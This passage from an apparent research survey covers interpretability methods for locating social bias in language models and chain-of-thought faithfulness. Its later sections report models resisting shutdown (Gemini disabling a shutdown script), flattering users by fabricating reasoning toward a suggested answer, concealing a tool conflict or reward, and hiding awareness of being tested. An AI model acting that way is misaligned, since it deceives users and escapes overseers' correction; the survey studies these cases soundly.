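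They argue that even this core isn't essential. Removing any one of its three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. It's puzzling that the second removal matters so much, since the first already breaks the chain. When they split the task by the order of the names and banned all three edges, they still found accurate circuits for each half. For the whole task, a search without those edges didn't reach 80% accuracy. The core therefore seems more important than the paper's title suggests.

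### Why there might be so many

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that different circuits can give the same answers. A model with E edges has E! / (s! (E − s)!) possible circuits of s edges, which is a huge number for a real model. Each circuit produces a set of logits on the test prompts. If we divide the range of possible logits into small boxes and there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall into the same box and give nearly identical logits. Such small differences won't change the answers as long as the model's logits favor them by a clear margin.

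The proof treats the effects of edges as approximately additive and leaves out the model's rescaling steps. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of prompts, so the guarantee disappears if the test set is large enough. And the proof assumes that two circuits in the same box agree with the full model, but being in the same box only means that they agree with each other.

The number of valid circuits also depends on what researchers require of them. Chen and colleagues ran a third method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. When a circuit had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34%. When it only had to do well on the task's own answers, this fell to 6.4%. Bias studies usually require a circuit only to reproduce a single average score, which is a weak requirement, so we should expect many circuits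 to meet it.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers the alternative interpretation that different-looking circuits can carry out the same computation. The researchers gave five Pythia models a simple copying task, using common tokens in some prompts and rare ones in others, and extracted 75 circuits. Edges that seemed specific to rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers trained small models to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

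They also found that a common shortcut for scoring circuits inflated measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The shortcut keeps every outgoing connection from any component in the circuit, rather than only the selected edges.

If Chen and colleagues are right, researchers can still say how much a set of edges affects a bias compared with random edges, and that a circuit is one way to produce the behaviour. But they can't call the circuit the only source of the bias or assume that removing it will eliminate the bias, because the model might produce the same bias by another route.

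Researchers also can't conclude that a model has two mechanisms just because they found two different circuits. Chandna and colleagues found almost no overlap between the edges involved in nationality bias and those involved in gender bias, and infer that models represent these biases in separate modules. To support that, they would need to show that removing the gender edges doesn't change nationality bias, and that the nationality edges can't reproduce gender bias.

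### Localised or distributed?

Researchers usually use "localised" to mean that a small set of components has a large effect on bias, and "distributed" to mean that much of the bias remains when they remove such a set, so both terms can apply to the same model.

The largest effect from a small set comes from Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. They asked models to fill in blanks such as "___ are always too sensitive", where "women" is the more biased answer and "men" the less biased one. To score a neuron, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value w in m steps and averaged the gradients of the gap between the two answers:

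score = (w/m) Σₖ ∂[P(more biased) − P(less biased)]/∂w, taken at activation (k/m)w

They then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and measured bias on ambiguous BBQ questions in four languages. They also tested general knowledge.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Knowledge before | Knowledge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B (instruction-tuned) | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
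| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Most of these neurons were in the top layers, although in Llama those for disability bias were mainly in early layers. Some of the 85% reduction in Llama may come from the damage that lowered its knowledge score, because a model that answers BBQ at random has a bias score of about zero.

Gamboa and colleagues also tried selecting neurons that were active mainly on text with one type of bias. Silencing those neurons reduced bias by only 20%, 1% and 5% in the same three models. If they had used only this method, they could easily have concluded that the bias was spread across many neurons.

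*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) used probes to tell stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences, with 73% accuracy in GPT-2 Small and 80% in Llama 3.2 1B. Removing about 5% of the values that the probes read from attention heads reduced their accuracy to chance. But setting the most influential of these values to zero inside the models barely changed their scores on StereoSet, where 50 is neutral. The score went from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 Small and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama.

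D'Souza suggests that removing a few neurons makes little difference because many others carry the same information. That may be right, but the experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that the model doesn't use the values the probe relied on. Hu and colleagues argue that sensitivity to race is distributed. The same doubt doesn't apply to their argument, because reversing the neurons they found did change answers, but they searched only the last four layers.

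*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports on circuits for toxicity and sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B. When the researchers changed the example texts, pairs of circuits shared 58% to 77% of their combined edges. The directions they calculated from those circuits were much more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Many different edges can contribute to the same direction, so a bias may look more scattered when researchers count edges than when they measure directions.

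The choice of threshold can reverse the conclusion even within one study. In GPT-2 Small, the bias looks concentrated because 30 edges are enough to keep 39% of the ingroup score. But changing the top 10% of edges (more than 3,000) removes only 15% of the measured bias, which suggests it is distributed. Both results can hold if a few edges can produce part of the bias and many others can compensate for their loss.

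Model size probably matters too, though the evidence is thin. Prama and colleagues found that ingroup and outgroup circuits shared 76% of their edges in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* also found that circuits were less stable in larger models. But the four models differ in design, training data and size, and a fixed number of edges is a much smaller fraction of a large model. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to compare models from one family, trained on the same data, and keep the same fraction of edges in each.

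## Tracing a single answer through learned features

The bias circuits described so far consist mostly of attention heads and whole MLP layers. A list of their connections shows where information about a group travels, but not what the information is. The lists are also based on averages over many prompts, which can hide how the model reached any one answer. To explain why a model rejected Todd Baker, researchers need parts they can interpret and a way to follow them through a single prompt.

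### Superposition

Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, may make many neurons hard to interpret, even though neurons are the obvious parts to use for tracing an answer. A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a model can represent far more features if their directions overlap slightly.

For example, three features can share a two-dimensional space if their directions are 120° apart:

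(1, 0), (−½, √3/2), (−½, −√3/2)

When only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. When the first two features are active together, each with a strength of 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature looks half as strong as it is. The arrangement works well only if few features are active at once. This is plausible for text, since most tokens have nothing to do with driving licences or Morehouse College.

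The example also shows why a neuron might look confusing. If the first coordinate were a neuron, its value would change with all three features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the separate features. It takes an activation x, scores every feature in a large dictionary, and rebuilds the activation from the features with positive scores:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

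x̂ = W_dec z + b

ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and b and c are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and zᵢ measures how active feature i is. The language model's own weights stay fixed while training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A high λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at one, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making z small and the directions long.

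Some newer sparse autoencoders drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k highest-scoring features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied public autoencoders for Pythia-70M that keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token position. At layers 3 and 4, these autoencoders leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

Because training uses no labels, a dictionary can reveal an association that nobody thought to test, which is its main advantage over a probe. Researchers name each feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active.

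In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) looked for racial associations in Google's Gemma 2 models. They found a feature that was active on phrases such as "African American", but also on words such as "incarceration". They then steered the models by increasing the feature's activation as the models generated text. This made the models write about Black patients, and it also affected a clinical judgement by raising the risk they assigned to a patient becoming belligerent.

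Steering was less useful as a remedy. It reduced bias in simple settings but did much less on realistic clinical tasks, possibly because a long clinical note contains many indirect cues to race. Hu and colleagues found that different neurons responded to such cues, and a single feature is unlikely to cover them all.

### From autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that an autoencoder feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Tracing one feature back through an MLP layer therefore means accounting for all those neurons.

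An alternative, the transcoder, replaces an MLP layer. It learns to predict the layer's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Earlier features can then affect later ones through simple sums, without going through the original neurons.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, went further with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y^ℓ is the true MLP output there, the transcoder computes

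a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k, summed over layers k from 1 to ℓ

JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold. Training minimises

loss = Σ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

where the first sum covers layers and the second covers all features. Wᵢ contains everything feature i writes, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. The charge is closer to a count of active features than the one in the autoencoder's loss.

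Explanations are shorter when transcoder features can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced that chain with features in the first layer.

### Building an attribution graph

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. It uses a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features that Anthropic trained on the model. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have reached that answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

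To build the graph, the researchers run the prompt and record which transcoder features are active. They replace the MLP layers with these features and add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. They also fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as Claude 3.5 Haiku on this prompt, and the direct effects between its features are linear.

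The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate answers. The connection from a source s to a target t has the value

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, and w(s → t) sums over every direct path from the source's output to the target's input, including paths through attention heads. Adding the incoming values gives the target's score before its threshold is applied. In a made-up example, a Texas feature might receive 2.0 from a Dallas feature, 0.6 from a feature for "state" and −0.1 from an error node, for a score of 2.5.

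Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute values of the connections and rescale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. Calling the resulting matrix A, they calculate influence over paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If Dallas supplies 60% of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 50% of the input to "Austin", that path contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The researchers keep the nodes and connections that most influence the answer. In Ameisen and colleagues' default settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

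People then label each remaining feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, the tokens it promotes and the features it connects to. They group features that play the same role. In the Dallas graph, one group represents Texas and another promotes the names of capitals. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed, so two people could draw different diagrams from the same graph.

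The finished diagram has a path from Dallas to Texas, and Texas combines with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". It also has a shortcut to the answer, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

The account so far describes the replacement network. To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku works the same way, Lindsey and colleagues first settled the features' labels and groups, then changed the features inside the original model. Setting the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their usual value weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers did the same to the features that promote capitals, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and inserted the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

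The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because merely damaging the model wouldn't make it name the correct capital of a different state. Effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the researchers hold part of the network at chosen values during an intervention, which guarantees that some of those effects match the graph.

### A medical decision

A second example is closer to the decisions that bias researchers study. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant with severe upper abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea and a blood pressure of 162/98. The question was which one other symptom to check for, and the model answered visual disturbances.

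The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that did not appear in the prompt. Pregnancy features contributed most to these, followed by blood pressure features. Other features represented gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

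A researcher could use the same procedure to see whether features for a patient's race contribute to a diagnosis. But the graphs aren't always this clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model chose to ask about chest pain. Features for acute coronary syndrome supported this answer, but they received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. The graph didn't show clearly why the model had considered that condition.

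Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from these successes, including one in which the model worked backwards from an answer the user had suggested. These cases show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

### What the replacement network misses

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for a smaller 18-layer model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model with transcoder features and left out error nodes, its top token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident, so the match rate on ordinary text may be higher.

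Error nodes make the outputs match but don't explain anything. Nobody can label them, and they have no inputs, so a trace stops when it reaches one.

The replacement network can also produce the same outputs as the original model through different mechanisms. Across pairs of features, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model, which is good enough for choosing what to test. When the researchers altered both networks in the same way, the resulting changes were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but differed more with each subsequent layer.

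Cross-layer transcoders may make some of these discrepancies worse. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical model whose computation the researchers knew. The transcoder could rewrite a long chain of steps as a sum of short chains, reproducing the model's behaviour while hiding the intermediate steps, and common sparsity penalties could encourage this. The short Copenhagen explanation has the same weakness. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph did not.

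Holding the attention weights fixed is probably a bigger problem for studies of bias, because the graph can then show what a head copied but not why it attended to that position. If a hiring model pays more attention to an employment gap when the candidate is called Todd, the graph could show that the gap counted against him, but it would leave out the effect of his name on attention.

### Features near the cutoff

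Li tested a different source of error, which arises because a dictionary keeps some features and discards others. Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0. If an intervention raises the third score by 0.2, that feature's activation jumps from 0 to 3.2 and the second's falls from 3.1 to 0. A standard attribution graph predicts no change in either, because it holds the set of active features fixed.

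This happened often in autoencoders for small Pythia models. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of autoencoders. In those cases, the features that became active or inactive accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change. Reducing a feature by only 10% changed which features were active less often, in 19% to 25% of cases.

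Li's remedy, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top features again. On one pair of autoencoders, the median error fell from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 1 is the error from predicting no change.

Although the margin graph predicted features better than the standard one, it was less accurate at predicting how the model's output would change on a test of subject–verb agreement. The features that enter and leave exaggerate the change inside the model. Many of the missed features may therefore matter more to the autoencoder's description than to the model's answer.

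The problem also depends on the type of dictionary. In a pair of autoencoders that kept every feature with a positive score, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change, because feature activations in these autoencoders rise smoothly from zero. The transcoders used to build Anthropic's graphs have thresholds, so their features can jump too, but Li didn't test those transcoders.

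### Transcoder features that match neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied how much transcoders add to the neurons they replace. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features that read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron. They called these "neuron features" and usually required a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 for both directions.

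In the later layers of the four Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up between 5.9% and 37.1% of the dictionary but between 57.9% and 82.8% of all feature activations. They were also common in attribution graphs, making up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder except one. They were much rarer in early layers.

The other features seem to depend more on the particular training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from different random starting points and looked for features that recurred. In transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Their conclusion that only neuron features are consistent is too strong for large transcoders. With a million features, about 22,000 recurred, and fewer than half matched a neuron.

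Neurons also worked well as a replacement network. The researchers kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction to their combined output. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original model's than with transcoders, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs more accurately. So part of what a transcoder learns may improve its reconstruction without affecting the model's answers.

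Transcoder features were much better than neurons at detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the best feature or neuron for each was most active on the phrase itself. This was true for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and almost none with neurons. A researcher looking for a model's response to "Morehouse College" would probably find it more easily with a transcoder.

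### Query circuits

Researchers can also trace a single answer without a replacement network. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for a small set of connections inside the original model that reproduces its answer to one question. They score connections with EAP-IG, the gradient method that Owusu and colleagues applied to anchoring, but they don't average the scores over a dataset.

The usual measure of faithfulness works badly on single questions, because it divides by the gap between the full model's scores on the original and corrupted prompts, which may be tiny. On one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04, the corrupted prompt −0.16 and the circuit 0.10. The circuit's faithfulness was more than 2, although it favoured the correct answer and the full model didn't. Wu and Barez use a bounded measure instead:

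NDF = 1 − min(|full − circuit| / |full − corrupted|, 1)

For the marketing question, the difference between the circuit and the full model is 0.14 and the denominator is 0.12, so the score is 0.

Finding the circuit for a single prompt is also harder, because gradients are noisy and there are no other prompts to average over. Averaging normally dilutes connections that score highly by accident. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, EAP-IG had to include about 100,000 of the 386,713 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before it beat a random selection.

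Wu and Barez noticed that when a search on the original question failed, a search on a paraphrase could still find a small circuit that worked on the original. They therefore sample several candidates and keep the best. With this method, circuits containing 1.3% of the connections recovered an average of about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question.

In the 1B Llama model, 1.3% is still about 5,000 connections, linking unlabeled attention heads and MLP layers. Choosing the best of several candidates also makes it easier to find a circuit that matches the answer by luck, and Chen and colleagues have shown that many different circuits can do the same job. Query circuits avoid the errors of a replacement network but lack the readable steps that made the Dallas example persuasive. Wu and Barez regard the two methods as complementary and suggest using autoencoders afterwards to interpret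 what a circuit carries.

### Neurons or dictionaries?

Researchers first argued for dictionaries of learned features because individual neurons were hard to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. The same year, OpenAI researchers counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by their most lenient measure. More recently, Ameisen and colleagues set neurons' weak activations to zero and compared those neurons with transcoders, which did better on every measure they used.

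Both of the 2023 figures appear in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026). Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the field drew the wrong lesson from them, and proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons are already understandable. Cammarata started the OpenAI project and helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition.

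That circuit was in InceptionV1, an image model. A car detector seemed to spread its information over several neurons that detect dogs, as if the model were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit like it. The last layer of InceptionV1 contained almost no interpretable neurons, which Cammarata attributes to the model's architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design that left the model's size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

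Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these sets of activations had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Some apparently unrelated functions had a common origin. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy".

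It isn't obvious whether that neuron has one function or three. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such judgements and on how many weak activations the audit includes. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably harder to interpret over their full range.

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that the weak activations matter little. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a description as vague as "American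 politics" would rule out most random text. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

These results are strong enough that researchers should try neurons before training a dictionary, especially in later layers. They are less reassuring for studies of bias, because a preference for one name may shift the logit difference only slightly, and many weak activations could produce that shift without much effect on average loss. Repeating a name-swap test after removing the weak activations would show whether they contribute to the preference.

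Even if a model's features were perfectly separated, the connections between them wouldn't be easy to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that the features would still have to communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions. As a result, two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that does nothing useful.

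### Why two laboratories changed direction

While this dispute continued, two of the largest interpretability teams lowered the priority of decomposing whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced Google DeepMind's change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging its progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Reconstruction error fell, but the team couldn't say what the improvement made possible.

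The researchers learned more from practical tests. They had expected a classifier built from a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing specific knowledge from models. They were useful for discovering things nobody had looked for, such as a hidden goal. But when researchers already know what they want to study, Nanda and colleagues recommend building a dataset for it. Following that advice, a study of a suspected racial bias should start with prompt pairs and a probe, and use an autoencoder to look for associations the researchers haven't thought of.

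In an example from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

Nanda and colleagues also advise trying methods that don't look inside the model. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script during a test, they read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They then stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied.

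Anthropic's team gives different reasons for its priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so researchers may miss more if they only read the outputs. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models behaved badly, which often depends on understanding what was happening inside the model at the time. Lindsey mainly argues that interpretability has become urgent, whereas Google DeepMind argues that a resource-intensive method had often failed to beat methods that needed fewer resources.

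Critics of the change think it will favor the wrong research. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that curiosity drives the most important scientific advances, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum essay, objects to using methods based only on outputs as baselines. Interpretability methods have overhead that those methods don't, so the projects that survive the comparison may be the ones that improve a score, whether or not they explain anything. Another objection is that if neurons are already legible, as Cammarata hypothesizes, the disappointing results for autoencoders are evidence against one tool, and full decomposition may still be possible.

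Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should keep pursuing the older aim, though they expect too many people to choose curiosity-driven work. They also argue that a practical test can measure understanding. In one such test, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. A bias researcher could similarly train a hiring model to prefer graduates of one college, then check whether a colleague with an attribution graph identifies the college sooner than one who can only change details on résumés.

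## Comparing a model's stated reasons with its internal ones

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning "faithful" if it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. If a model's chain of thought were faithful, researchers could read it to learn why the model rejected Todd Baker, without tracing any features. Reasoning can be correct and persuasive without being faithful, just as an employer can give a good reason for a decision that had another cause.

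### Planting a hint

Researchers have no record of the true computation to check a model's stated reasoning against, so they usually add a cue whose effect they can measure. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably affected the answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it. When Anthropic tried this with its own reasoning models, they often didn't mention the hint even when they had evidently used it (Bergmann, 2026, *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*).

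The test has to allow for chance, because a model that samples its output may change its answer even without a hint. In an invented example, a model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions. When researchers repeat the questions without the hint, it switches to that option on 20. The hint accounts for about 180 of the 200 switches. If the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 50 cases, it leaves out the cause of at least about 130 switches.

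Researchers can run the same kind of test by changing the name on a résumé. If the model's decision changes with the name but its written reasons mention only experience, those reasons are incomplete. The reasons given by hiring models were incomplete in this way because they never mentioned race.

Counting mentions is a crude measure, since a model may bring up a hint only to claim that it ignored it. *Monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, instead measures how well a second model can detect a behaviour by reading the reasoning:

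score = true positive rate × true negative rate

If the second model flags 90% of the cases where the first used a hint and leaves 80% of the others unflagged, its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A model that flagged every case would score zero, because it would leave none of the others unflagged.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A hint test can show that a model's written reasoning left something out, but it can't show what the model did instead. Lindsey and colleagues found out what the model did on one prompt by building an attribution graph, which traces the features behind a single answer. In the prompt, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by five and round down, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by five and confirmed the user's answer.

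In the graph, the value 0.8 depended on the user's 4 and on the later multiplication by five. The model had worked backward from the suggested answer to get the cosine (4 / 5 = 0.8), then written the steps in the opposite order. When the user didn't suggest an answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. On an easier problem that needed a square root, the graph matched the written steps. So the same model's written reasoning can be faithful on some problems but not others, with little difference in style.

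### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

Researchers can use a probe to look for an answer that the model settled on early. They save the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and train the probe to predict the model's final verdict from it.

High accuracy on this test doesn't necessarily mean that the model decided early. The model may say "Yes" far more often than "No", in which case a probe that always predicts "Yes" would score well. A classifier that reads only the résumé's text might also do well, because strong candidates will usually get a "Yes" even if the model decides late. Accuracy is also limited when the model's answer varies between runs. Suppose the model reasons ten times about the same résumé and accepts it seven times. The activation at the end of the prompt is identical in all ten runs, so a probe makes the same prediction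 each time and can be right about at most seven of them.

Researchers can test this more directly by changing the model's written reasoning. If they replace the steps with ones that favour the opposite verdict and the answer stays the same, the written reasoning probably had little influence on the answer.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 computed an answer early. A user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

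In one attribution graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model was reading the question. When it wrote its answer, 491, the model attended to both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly to its own. Anyone reading the conversation would assume that the answer came from the tool. This is a single case, and the sum was easy enough for the model to do without writing anything, so it is weak evidence of how often models settle harder questions in advance.

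### Translating activations into sentences

The researchers first suspected this explanation after using a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average rebuilding error:

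loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word's vector. The researchers therefore first train both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor reconstruct h more accurately, and the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. The final FVE is between 0.6 and 0.8.

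The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also used five tests in which they knew what the activations should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the Opus 4.6 version went from 83% to 86%. A language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are mainly useful for comparing versions of the autoencoder.

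Edited descriptions give better evidence. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had instructions that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activation at one token, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. Since the edit didn't name any number, it can't have worked just by making a particular word more likely. However, the behaviour changes with small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

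The case most relevant to social bias began when early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker before the user mentioned vodka and long before the model wrote any Russian. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers found the same pattern in four more conversations, each with a different language. They suspected faulty training examples, and later found some that paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response. A bias researcher could similarly check the descriptions for a guess about an applicant's race. The descriptions can already include a user's gender or occupation when the text gives clues.

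### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and researchers usually notice that recognition only when the model writes it down. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

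To measure how common test awareness was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

The 5% threshold is fairly low. The method flagged 2 of 50 responses (4%) in ordinary coding sessions, and with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. An evaluation that scores 6% might therefore be no different from normal use. Some descriptions also only named a benchmark whose format the model had recognised, which isn't quite the same as the model believing it is being tested.

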